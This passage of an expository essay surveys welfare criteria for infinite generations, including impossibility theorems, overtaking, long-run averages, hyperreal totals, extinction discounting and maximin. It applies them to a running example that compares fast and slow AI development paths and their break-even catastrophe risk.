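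The meaning of continuity depends on when two streams count as close, which mathematicians call the choice of topology. Diamond works with two.

Under the product topology, a sequence of streams approaches a given stream if each generation's welfare approaches its level in that stream, however slowly this happens for distant generations. By anonymity, the slow path is as good as a stream in which the 10 falls to generation 100, or to generation 1,000,000. As the 10 moves to later generations, these streams approach endless 20s, so by continuity the slow path is at least as good as endless 20s, which violates strong Pareto. But this form of continuity already assumes much of what is in dispute, because it counts extinction after a million generations at 20 as a small departure from an endless future, and as a smaller one the later extinction comes.

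The other topology, the sup topology, measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap in any one generation's welfare. A stream of 20s with a single 10 is therefore 10 away from endless 20s wherever the 10 falls. This version of Diamond's result is more troubling because the conflict remains even though the definition of closeness treats distant generations the same as near ones.

A related conflict arises when we replace anonymity with a preference for equality. *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2006) uses only weak Pareto, which ranks one stream above another if every generation is better off. In a stream where generation n gets 20/n, welfare falls towards 0 (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), but weak Pareto still ranks the stream above endless 0s. If the first thousand generations share their total welfare equally,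 each gets about 0.15 and every later generation gets less than 0.02, so the new stream is very close to endless 0s. When enough generations share in this way, continuity implies that the original stream is better than the equalised one. An egalitarian cannot accept this, because equalising moved welfare from rich to poor without losing any. The conflict arises even if the ranking is neither complete nor transitive.

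The easiest response is to give up continuity. Roemer doubts that anyone's intuitions extend far enough to support such axioms, and his doubt seems strongest for continuity. Few people have a view about which topology suits infinite streams of welfare, and Lauwers notes that with another choice of distance every ranking is continuous, so the requirement becomes empty. Anonymity and strong Pareto are much easier to defend directly.

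### No scoring function, with or without continuity

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that a criterion that gives each infinite stream a numerical score cannot satisfy both strong Pareto and anonymity. This holds even without continuity, when similar streams can receive very different scores.

The conflict arises even when every generation's welfare is either 0 or 1. The proof constructs so many welfare streams that no assignment of real numbers to them can meet all the requirements.

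All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream x(r) in which generation n gets 1 if qₙ is below r and 0 otherwise. A larger r gives a better stream, because infinitely many fractions lie between any two real numbers.

Next, let y(r) be x(r) with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) scores higher than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.

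Now let s be any number larger than r. If the generation we raised also has 1 in x(s), then no generation is better off in y(r) than in x(s), and infinitely many are worse off, so y(r) scores lower than x(s). If the generation we raised has 0 in x(s), we swap its 1 in y(r) with the 0 of a generation whose fraction lies between r and s. By anonymity, the swapped stream has the same score as y(r), and the same comparison shows that this score is lower than that of x(s).

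The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 has a gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so each of these real numbers would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no function can assign these scores.

Diamond's result for the sup topology follows from this theorem, because any complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in that topology can be represented by a numerical score. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, show that the conflict remains even if the criterion is allowed to ignore gains to finitely many generations.

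The theorem matters for AI policy because the break-even formula, (F − S)/(F − E), needs a score for each outcome. An analyst can always assign scores to the three streams of the running example, but by the theorem, no single rule can score every stream a policy might produce while treating generations alike and counting every gain.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking does not have to come from scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete and transitive rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity. His proof starts from the comparisons that these two requirements together determine. One stream is at least as good as another if, after finitely many swaps, no generation in it is worse off than in the other. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as (10, 20, 20, …) and (15, 15, 20, …). Svensson ranks the remaining pairs using the axiom of choice,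 a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

Svensson's proof shows that the gaps can be filled consistently, but doesn't show how. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers, in a 2010 paper, proved by different methods that no proof could show how. Any such ranking could be used to define sets so irregular that mathematicians can prove they exist only with the axiom of choice or a similar assumption. Lauwers's theorem holds even when welfare is always 0 or 1 and the Pareto condition applies only when infinitely many generations gain. Svensson's rankings are therefore no use to an analyst, who could not find out how they rank the options in a hard case.

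Zame also claimed that a ranking of this kind must leave almost all pairs of streams tied. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disproved this with a small change to Svensson's construction. Their ranking is complete, satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and ties two streams only when one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Impartial rankings therefore need not be indecisive. But their ranking also depends on the axiom of choice, and Zame's result that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking still stands.

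The remaining option is to accept an explicit ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, as the overtaking criterion does. This criterion is anonymous, but it still counts a loss to a single generation when everyone else's welfare stays the same. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* leaves out incomplete rankings when it presents the choice as one between discounting and counting generations so equally that no single one counts at all.

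Leaving pairs unranked can even be the impartial choice. The streams A = (20, 10, 20, 10, …) and B = (10, 20, 10, 20, …) seem to differ only in who goes first. If B were at least as good as A, stationarity would preserve that ranking when a generation at 20 is added to the front of each. This addition turns B into A and A into (20, 20, 10, 20, …), so A would be at least as good as this new stream. But the new stream is better than B by strong Pareto, so A would be better than B, which contradicts the assumption. Anyone who accepts strong Pareto and stationarity must therefore either prefer A, the stream that starts well, or decline to compare the two.

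### What the papers of late 2026 add

*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) constructs an explicit scoring function for cases where welfare comes in steps. The function satisfies anonymity, stationarity and a condition close to weak Pareto, under which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain.

On a scale with a lowest level, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the rule first counts the generations at the lowest level in each stream and ranks the stream with fewer as better. If the counts are equal, it compares the counts at the next level up, and so on. It stops at the first level that infinitely many generations share, so higher levels do not affect the ranking. The paper turns this ordering into a score.

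The function correctly ranks the fast path without a catastrophe above the slow path, because only the slow path has a generation at 10. But it ties endless 10s with (10, 20, 10, 20, …), since both have infinitely many generations at 10, so doubling the welfare of every second generation forever makes no difference to the score. This is a serious drawback to accept for the sake of having a score, and the function cannot avoid every such failure, because Basu and Mitra's theorem applies even when there are only two welfare levels.

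The step scale is also essential. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a function with these Pareto and anonymity properties exists only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. A five-step scale meets this condition, but a scale that allows every value between 0 and 20 does not. Whether the restriction is acceptable depends on whether welfare has a smallest meaningful unit. It is probably acceptable for practical work, since nobody can measure welfare very finely.

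Dubey and Laguzzi's November paper, *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026), distinguishes whether a ranking has a numerical score from whether anyone can describe it explicitly. When every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member, the paper gives an explicit complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and favours narrowing the gap between a rich and a poor generation, even at some loss in total welfare. No numerical score can represent this ranking on the five-step scale. The ranking is not anonymous, however, because it breaks ties in favour of earlier generations. It therefore places (20, 10, 20, 20, …) above the slow path.

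### If humanity is certain to end

All these theorems concern infinite streams. If the number of generations is known and fixed, adding up their welfare with equal weights satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability, and ranks every pair of streams. A discussion in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records Koopmans's finding that a zero discount rate works for a finite horizon but fails for an infinite one.

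Humanity will probably not last forever, but nobody knows when it will end. If there is a latest possible date, however remote, the analyst can add up welfare in each possible history and take the expected value. This value is finite, so the impossibility no longer arises.

Without a latest date, a constant risk of extinction has the same effect, as in Roemer's derivation. With the background hazard of 2.5% per generation, the expected total for the slow path is 790, and swapping its first two levels raises it to 790.25. Strictly speaking, this change violates anonymity, but only because the second generation might not exist to receive its level of 20.

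The conflict can return if the chance of extinction per generation, p, is uncertain. Suppose p is constant, but the analyst considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that generation t exists is the average of (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ over all values of p, which is 1/t. Humanity is certain to end, but the expected number of generations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The slow path and the successful fast path both have infinite expected totals, so the analyst again needs a criterion for endless sums. A risk that falls quickly enough, as it may in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, causes the same difficulty.

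A finite horizon does not remove Mintz-Woo's worry that small benefits to many later people could outweigh large losses today. With equal weights and only forty generations, the first should give up 10 units of welfare if each of the other 39 gains more than 0.26. If humanity had a million years left, a gain of 0.00025 each would be enough. According to Lauwers, Kenneth Arrow had a similar objection to equal weights.

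This is a reason to limit what one generation owes the rest, and an analyst can set such a limit without giving later welfare less weight. The impossibility theorems give little support to a discount factor as low as 0.6, since a small, constant extinction risk already makes the sums finite.

### Properties kept and lost

The table shows which requirements the main criteria meet when welfare streams are infinite. Continuity is defined with respect to the sup topology. Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim's rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the greatest weight to the worst-off generation, less to the next worst-off and so on, regardless of when they live. The entries for sustainable preferences apply only to streams in which welfare converges to some level, because the general version also relies on objects that nobody can construct. Discounted utilitarianism is the only criterion in the table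 that makes the present a dictator in Chichilnisky's sense.

| Criterion | Ranks every pair | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Continuity | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overtaking criterion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sustainable preferences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
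| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dubey and Laguzzi's function, on a five-step scale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes |
| Svensson's rankings | Yes, but not explicitly | Yes | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |

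## Adding up welfare without discounting

An explicit ranking that satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto must leave some pairs of streams unranked, though not necessarily many. To apply the usual undiscounted criteria, an analyst adds up welfare over the first generations of each stream, compares the totals, and checks whether the comparison still holds as more generations are included.

### Comparing endless totals

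Ramsey, who refused to discount, avoided infinite totals by adding up shortfalls. He assumed welfare has a highest attainable level, which he called bliss, and looked for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it. If bliss in the running example is 20, the slow path falls short by 10 in the first generation and by nothing afterwards, while the fast path without a catastrophe never falls short. With a catastrophe, the total shortfall is infinite if missing generations count as 0. But a path with welfare of 10 forever and one with 15 forever also have infinite shortfalls, so Ramsey's method cannot rank them. It works only for paths that reach bliss or approach it quickly.

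Later economists compared running totals directly, which requires no bliss level. For two streams x and y, their main criteria are:

- Overtaking: x is better than y if, from some generation on, its running total is always higher. The streams tie if the totals eventually stay equal.
- Catching up: x is at least as good as y if, from some generation on, its running total is never lower.
- Basu and Mitra's utilitarian relation, from 2007: x is at least as good as y if there is a generation up to which x has at least as high a total, and after which nobody is worse off in x.

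| Streams compared | Overtaking | Catching up | Basu and Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 20, 20, …) and (15, 15, 20, 20, …) | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| (20, 20, 10, 20, 20, 10, …) and (10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 20, …) | First is better | First is better | Unranked |
| (20, 10, 20, 10, …) and (10, 20, 10, 20, …) | Unranked | First is better | Unranked |
| (15, 10, 20, 10, 20, …) and (10, 20, 10, 20, 10, …) | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

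Anonymity and strong Pareto alone do not rank the pair in the top row, but adding up welfare makes it a tie. Basu and Mitra's relation, which ranks the fewest pairs of the three, leaves the second row unranked because every third generation is worse off in the first stream, even though that stream's lead keeps growing. In the bottom row, the first stream is ahead by 5 after an odd number of generations and behind by 5 after an even number, so none of the criteria can rank the pair.

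Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, discusses fixed-step catching up, a variant that compares running totals only at regular intervals. If we compare totals after every second generation, the second stream in the bottom row is always ahead by 5, so it ranks as better. But this variant treats the pair in the third row as tied, and adding a generation at 20 to the front of both streams breaks the tie, which violates stationarity.

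### Why overtaking has no numerical score

Overtaking ranks welfare streams but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. A numerical score would do both, but Crespo and colleagues proved that no score can reproduce the overtaking ranking, even if welfare can take only two levels.

Their proof reuses Basu and Mitra's streams x(r), in which generation n gets 1 if the nth fraction is below r and 0 otherwise. For any r, the proof takes an infinite sequence of fractions that decreases towards r and also raises the corresponding generations to 1. The new stream overtakes x(r) because infinitely many generations gain and none loses.

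But for any s larger than r, x(s) overtakes the raised stream. All but finitely many fractions in the sequence lie below s, so only finitely many generations are worse off in x(s). Infinitely many are better off, because the sequence leaves out infinitely many fractions between r and s. Each real number therefore needs its own gap between scores, which is impossible for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

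An analyst can respond by using a less sensitive criterion that does have a score, or by using a larger system of numbers.

### The long-run average

The long-run average, also called the Cesàro average, is the value that average welfare per generation approaches as more generations are counted. An endless stream of 20s scores 20, and (20, 10, 20, 10, …) scores 15.

Nakamura proves that, among streams for which this average exists, it gives the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies anonymity, continuity in the sup topology and these three axioms:

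- Uniform Pareto: a stream is better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to one generation's welfare in both streams leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Mean consistency: cut both streams off after some generation, and give everyone later the average welfare up to that point. If the first stream is at least as good as the second for every sufficiently late cut, it is at least as good overall.

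The central step shows that it does not matter which generation receives a given amount of welfare. Take two streams that begin (10, 20) and (15, 15) and are identical afterwards. Subtracting 5 from the second generation in both gives (10, 15) and (15, 10), which are equally good by anonymity. By one-generation additivity, the original streams must also be equally good. Repeating this step spreads welfare evenly over any finite number of generations, so only their average matters. Mean consistency extends the result to endless streams.

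Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − β puts it on the same scale as one generation's welfare. As β approaches 1, this rescaled sum approaches the long-run average whenever that average exists. The rescaled sum for the slow path is 10 + 10β, which approaches 20, while for the successful fast path it is 20 at every β.

The two paths therefore tie in the limit. The main weakness of the average is that it ignores any change that affects only finitely many generations. A million generations at 5 followed by endless 20s would score the same as endless 20s. This loss of strong Pareto is a serious drawback for a policy choice, because the score leaves out the welfare of many people, including everyone now alive. Nakamura treats it as a slight weakening that preserves completeness and continuity.

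Some streams also have no long-run average. If welfare alternates between 20 and 10 in blocks that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 generations and so on), the average eventually keeps swinging between about 13.3 and 16.7. The axioms above allow more than one ranking of such streams, but all of these rankings agree with catching up whenever it ranks one stream at least as high as another.

We can avoid the main weakness by comparing the discounted sums before letting β approach 1. The difference between the slow path and the successful fast path is then 10 at every β, so the first generation's gain still counts. This method, which Jonsson and Voorneveld characterised, also ranks the alternating streams in the third row of the table. The discounted sums of those streams differ by 10/(1 + β), which approaches 5 as β approaches 1. That is halfway between 10 and 0, the two leads that alternate in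 the running totals. However, the method is neither complete nor continuous.

### Infinite totals as numbers

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, still adds up welfare but expresses the total in hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities. Each hyperreal comes from an endless sequence of real numbers, so we can use a stream's running totals to define its infinite total. A stream of endless 1s has the running totals 1, 2, 3, and so on, which define the number Ord calls ω. A stream of endless 20s is worth 20ω, and the slow path is worth 20ω − 10.

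Two sequences define the same number if they differ in only finitely many entries. If they differ in infinitely many, the answer depends on a rule called an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of positions are large enough that sequences agreeing on them count as equal. There are many such rules, and nobody can fully specify one. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, some rules give ω/2 + 1/2 and others −ω/2. Ord's solution is to call a claim determinately true only if it holds under every rule. This ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does.

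The hyperreals therefore do not fill the gaps in overtaking, but they do measure how much better one stream is than another, which is necessary for weighing risks. Ord compares the long-run average to a dark camera filter, which makes a dazzling scene visible but hides detail in the shadows. Hyperreal totals show both infinite and finite differences.

They also count delay as a loss. The stream (0, 20, 20, …) is worth 20 less than endless 20s, even though it could be described as the same future starting one generation later. Strong Pareto requires it to be worth less, because lowering the first generation's welfare from 20 to 0 produces the same stream. Ord also admits that there is not yet a principled reason to stop the sum at ω rather than at some other infinite number.

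### Overtaking and the choice about AI

To apply overtaking to the running example, we can compare expected running totals. After T generations, the slow path has a total of 20T − 10. The fast path has 20T if all goes well and 5 if it does not, since generations that never exist add 0, so its expected total is 20T(1 − q) + 5q. The slow path is ahead when

q(20T − 5) > 10

This is true for any q above zero once T is large enough. If q is zero, the fast path stays ahead by 10 forever. The break-even risk is therefore zero. It is also zero for the late catastrophe, in which the doomed generation gets 15.

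| Probability of catastrophe | Generation at which the slow path takes the lead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6th |
| 1% | 51st |
| 0.1% | 501st |
| 1 in a million | 500,001st |

With Ord's numbers, the usual formula (F − S)/(F − E) gives a break-even risk of 10/(20ω − 5), which is above zero but smaller than any positive real number. The long-run average also ranks the slow path higher at every q above zero, but it ranks the two paths equally when q is zero.

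This verdict is an extreme version of an argument about finite futures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If ten billion people could live around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our galactic supercluster, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can plausibly change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

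If every year of the future is equally valuable, 1% of a billion-year future is worth ten million years. In the running example, the fast path gives the first generation an extra 10, which is worth 12.5 years of life at a level of 20. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years at that level, the break-even risk is about 12.5 in a billion, or 1 in 80 million.

Bostrom says that some discounting would not change the conclusion, but the rate has to be very small. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, postponing the whole future by ten years loses about 1% of its value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about ten years, not ten million. The same holds if the 0.1% is a yearly chance of extinction, so the argument depends on humanity becoming very safe at some point. It also depends on counting future people. In the same paper, Bostrom notes that anyone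 concerned only with existing people would have to give speed more weight, as his 2026 paper on superintelligence does.

Overtaking doesn't require an estimate of how long humanity will last, but this is also a weakness, because generations that will almost certainly never exist can determine the ranking. For example, under the uncertain hazard from the impossibility results, generation t exists with probability 1/t, so the running total grows very slowly. Overtaking ranks the slow path higher whether q is 10% or 1%, even though the slow path takes the lead at generation 107 in the first case and only after about 3.7 billion trillion generations in the second.

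### Extinction discounting as equal treatment

If humanity's expected future is finite, we can add up welfare without an overtaking criterion. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, argue that weighting each generation by its probability of existing treats generations equally. They derive these weights from fairness between people, whereas Roemer derived the same weights from the expected total.

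They start from a thought experiment by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which an impartial person chooses a policy without knowing whose life they will live, with an equal chance of living each one. For a finite population, this person would maximise average expected welfare. With infinitely many people, an equal-chance lottery is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive.

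Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore equalise the probabilities on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. Let σₜ be the probability that generation t exists and nₜ the number of people in it. The impartial person's chance of becoming any given member of that generation is νσₜ, where ν is the same for everyone. The chances have to add up to 1, so

ν(σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …) = 1

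This has a solution only if the sum in brackets is finite. That sum is the expected number of people who will ever live.

With the background hazard of 2.5% per generation and each generation counted as one unit, the sum is 40 and ν is 1/40. The chance of landing in the first generation is 2.5%, and in the tenth it is 2.0%. Expected welfare is 790/40, or 19.75, on the slow path and 20 on the successful fast path.

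The approach also requires an upper and a lower limit on each person's welfare. Otherwise, welfare could grow faster than the chance of survival falls, for example by 3% per generation against a hazard of 2.5%, and the expected total would be infinite again. Chichilnisky and colleagues limit only the welfare of each person, so extra lives can keep adding the same amount. This avoids Ord's objection to bounded utility, which is that a limit on total value forces people to change their values even in finite cases, for instance by denying that each additional happy life adds the same value.

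They also set the value of never existing at 0. This choice matters when a policy affects how many people live, because other critical levels would change the break-even risk.

The resulting weights decline over time only because later lives are less likely to exist. By contrast, a pure time preference of 2% a year gives a life that begins 35 years from now half the weight of one that begins today, even if both are certain to exist. With no time preference and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the later life has about 97% of the weight, and it would have full weight if we knew humanity would survive those 35 years.

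The hazard covers only dangers that human choices barely affect, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, so it does not include q. The expected total is 800(1 − q) + 5q for the fast path and 790 for the slow path. The two are equal when q is 10/795, or about 1.3%, the same break-even risk as at Stern's discount rate. With pure time preference added, the break-even risk was 23.2%.

Without discounting, the break-even risk depends little on what happens to the doomed generation and much more on the background hazard. In the late catastrophe, the break-even risk is 10/785, which still rounds to 1.3%, whereas under the benchmark the move to the late catastrophe raised it from 22.2% to 28.6%.

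| Background chance that each generation is the last | Expected number of generations | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 2.5% | 40 | 1.3% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 0.13% |

The break-even risk is roughly half the hazard, because the fast path's advantage is worth half a generation at 20. An analyst who is unsure of the hazard should average the expected totals, not the hazards. If hazards of 2.5% and 0.25% are equally likely, humanity can expect to last 220 generations, and the break-even risk is 0.23%. Using the average hazard of 1.375% would give 0.69%, three times as high. Ord explains that when the hazard is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest plausible value, so the possibility that humanity is fairly safe matters most.

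### How much early generations may have to give up

The main objection to undiscounted sums is that they can require enormous sacrifices from early generations. Kenneth Arrow, who attributed the point to Koopmans, imagined an investment open only to the first generation, in which each unit given up yields a small return to every later generation forever. Suppose each unit of welfare given up provides 0.01 to each later generation. After a hundred generations the total return equals the sacrifice, and every return after that is a net gain. The same is true of every further unit, so under overtaking the first generation should keep giving until it has almost nothing left. Arrow concluded that it is not morally acceptable to demand such high savings from any generation.

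The problem can persist even when extinction is possible. *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, 2010) assumes a constant chance of extinction at each date. In a growth model from this work, each generation divides its labour between production, leisure and teaching, and one teacher can train about 20 members of the next generation. Skilled labour can therefore grow almost twentyfold per generation, so a survival probability of 0.975 does not keep the expected total finite. Roemer reports that using the overtaking criterion instead favours paths that eventually grow very fast and "starve the early generations".

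A simplified version shows why. Welfare equals the labour left over after teaching, and the first generation has one unit of labour. If every generation puts half its labour into teaching, the first gets 0.5 and labour grows tenfold with each generation. If every generation puts in 90%, the first gets only 0.1, but labour grows eighteenfold. The second path has the higher running total from the fourth generation on, with or without the background hazard. A path with 99% in teaching eventually overtakes both, and a still higher share would eventually overtake that, so no path is best.

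A utilitarian can reply that welfare cannot grow like this forever. Chichilnisky and colleagues rule out the example by assuming that welfare is bounded, which is plausible for the quality of a life, if not for income. But very large sacrifices can still be acceptable when welfare is bounded. Suppose the fast path carried a 5% risk of catastrophe. With the background hazard included, the slow path would be better even if it put the first generation at −19, almost as far below zero as later generations are above it. Under overtaking, any level for the first generation would be acceptable, however small the risk.

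Another reply is that equal weights need not imply high savings if extra consumption adds little to the welfare of people who are already rich. Asheim and Buchholz proved that, under certain assumptions about technology, almost any path on which consumption never falls can be the best one by an undiscounted sum of welfare, given a suitable welfare function, which converts consumption into welfare. The assumptions require the path to be efficient, and Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that they hold in a climate emergency. Also, if an analyst picks the welfare function because it yields a comfortable savings rate, it no longer measures how well people's lives go.

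The utilitarian also cannot discount later welfare on the grounds that later generations will have better technology. Roemer calls this argument circular because their technology depends on how much earlier generations invest, which the criterion is supposed to decide.

The actual sacrifice may be smaller than the theory allows. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that cheaper wind and solar power have weakened Arrow's objection in climate policy. Arrow himself thought the case for limiting carbon dioxide held at any reasonable rate of time preference. The conclusion in the running example depends far more on that rate, though the example also overstates the sacrifice a short pause would require.

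The most persuasive reply is that the objection has little to do with time. Undiscounted sums can also require rich people to give up most of what they have for poor people alive today, and few people would fix that by giving less weight to those who live further away. If there is a limit to how much a person can be morally required to sacrifice, it should protect that person whoever benefits. Discounting instead gives later people less weight, even when the present generation is putting them at risk.

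Roemer sees the starving of early generations as a fault of utilitarianism itself rather than of overtaking in particular, because any rule that only adds up welfare allows large gains later to outweigh deprivation now. He and his colleagues would replace the sum with a rule that protects the worst-off generation.

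## Maximin for generations that are certain to exist

Roemer and his colleagues prefer maximin, which ranks welfare streams by the welfare level of their worst-off generation. In the running example, if AI causes no catastrophe, the worst-off generation lives at 10 on the slow path and at 20 on the fast path, so maximin favours the fast path. The comparison is this simple only if every generation is certain to exist. When a policy could end humanity, the analyst must also decide whether people who never live count as badly off.

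### Maximin and leximin

Maximin's main technical flaw is that it violates strong Pareto. Roemer shows this with the welfare streams (1, 2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest level in both is 1, even though the first stream gives the first generation the same welfare and every later generation twice as much.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, removes the flaw. If the worst-off generations in two streams are equally well off, leximin compares the next worst-off, and so on until two differ. It therefore ranks (1, 2, 2, 2, …) higher, since only one generation is at 1.

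But leximin isn't continuous. If every generation is at the same level above 1, such as 1.01, leximin ranks that stream above (1, 2, 2, 2, …), because its worst-off generation has more. As that level falls towards 1, the stream approaches (1, 1, 1, …), which leximin ranks below (1, 2, 2, 2, …).

Asheim, in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences*, lists two more drawbacks of leximin: it is incomplete, and no numerical score can represent it. The second follows from Basu and Mitra's theorem, because leximin satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. As an example of the first, leximin cannot rank (15, 10, 20, 10, 20, …) against (10, 20, 10, 20, 10, …), and neither could running totals. If we apply leximin to the generations so far, the stream that starts at 15 is better after every odd number of generations and worse after every even number.

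### Why Rawls chose a different rule for saving

Economists often call maximin Rawlsian. In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defends a similar rule, the difference principle, for people who live at the same time. It requires society to make the prospects of its least advantaged group as good as possible. But Rawls denies that the principle holds between generations, because later generations can do nothing to help a poor earlier one. Applied to saving, the principle would require either no saving or too little to build a society in which everyone can exercise equal liberties.

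Rawls also rejects the undiscounted sum because it may demand too much of early generations. He proposes a just savings principle instead and derives it from a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belong to.

The parties in the original position know that they are all contemporaries, so it is rational for them to save nothing, whatever other generations do. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Later generations cannot repay them. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

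Rawls therefore assumes that the parties care about at least their nearest descendants, and requires them to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, he later dropped the assumption about descendants and relied on the requirement. Brandstedt suggests instead that the parties have reasons of their own to provide for the future, because many of the things people value now depend on someone continuing them.

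Rawls gives no figures, but he expects the required savings rate to be low while a society is poor and higher as it gets richer. Once just institutions are secure, the required rate falls to zero, and each generation only has to preserve those institutions and their material base. Great wealth is not the aim, and Rawls thinks too much of it may be a hindrance.

In *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, Picchio (2024) explains that Rawls's just savings principle takes priority over the difference principle, so a generation may not help its own poor by consuming what its successors need to maintain just institutions. Picchio accepts Rawls's method but argues that the parties would choose a principle requiring continual growth if they had that option.

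### What maximin implies for saving

Other economists applied maximin to generations directly. In his 1973 review, *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow concluded that maximin would most likely lead to zero saving, because any saving makes the first generation worse off and benefits only people who will be richer. If technology improves by itself, later generations get richer even without saving. Maximin then implies negative saving, meaning that the present generation should run down its inherited capital if it can.

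Population growth changes this result, because each person would have less capital if society saved nothing. If technology stays the same, the savings rate should equal the population growth rate times the ratio of capital to yearly output. With population growth of 1% a year and capital worth three years of output, society should save 3% of its output.

Arrow and Partha Dasgupta also studied a version of maximin in which parents care about their children. A small example shows the difficulty they found. Suppose a society has a stock of 30, and whatever it does not consume grows by half before the next generation. It can then consume 10 per generation forever. Each generation's welfare is its own consumption plus 0.8 times its children's. Constant consumption gives every generation a welfare of 18, but alternating between consuming 0 and 25 gives them welfare of 20 and 25 in turn, so the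 alternating plan is better under maximin.

The plan fails one generation later. The children inherit a stock of 45, and if they apply maximin to themselves and later generations, they too should consume nothing and save for their children. The parents' welfare is then 0, because neither they nor their children consume anything.

HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* quotes Arrow's doubt that this "sawtooth pattern" matches any intuitive idea of justice. It also describes Guillermo Calvo's 1978 reply, which assumes that parents care about their children's overall welfare, including the welfare of the grandchildren and so on. Later generations may still want to change the plan, but they need not want to in a standard growth model.

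Arrow objected more basically to using family feeling as the basis for saving. As long as parents care more about themselves than about their children, relying on family feeling has much the same effect as discounting. It also suggests that only people with children should pay for schools and other investments in the future.

Robert Solow applied maximin in 1974 to an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, such as oil. Suppose yearly output is KᵃRᵇ, where K is capital and R is the amount of the resource used, and population and technology stay constant. If society invests the same amount every year, K grows steadily, and R can shrink in proportion to K to the power −a/b without reducing output. When a is larger than b, R shrinks fast enough that total use over all time is finite. A limited stock can then support constant consumption forever, and maximin selects the highest level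 that can last. Each generation uses up some of the resource but leaves enough extra capital to compensate.

### Whether maximin keeps the poor poor

Solow saw that this result is attractive only if the economy starts with enough capital for a decent life. Maximin gives no reason for anyone to have built up that capital. If a poor society can choose between (5, 5, 5, …) and (4.9, 20, 20, …), the first stream is better under maximin, although a loss of 0.1 to one generation would quadruple the welfare of all the others. The ranking is the same under leximin, because the worst-off generation's welfare differs between the two streams. Asheim's complaint that leximin may perpetuate poverty therefore applies to both criteria.

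Roemer defends maximin on the grounds that a person's date of birth is morally arbitrary. One generation should be better off than another only if the difference does not lower the welfare of the worst-off generation. Innovation can create such differences. If one generation invents the steam engine for its own use, later generations benefit without making the inventors worse off. Maximin therefore allows welfare to grow, but does not require anyone to make sacrifices for that growth.

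This fits Arrow's result about negative saving. The present generation can consume capital that it would otherwise leave behind, but it cannot use inventions that do not exist yet. Progress can therefore make later generations richer even when the present one consumes as much as it can.

Roemer also replies that growth seems valuable largely because it helps the very poor, and that a model with one person per generation leaves out inequality among people alive at the same time. If each generation had a rich and a poor member, one could favour raising today's poor to the level of today's rich and then sustaining that level. This is a good reply for a society that could end poverty by sharing what it has, but not for one in which everybody is poor.

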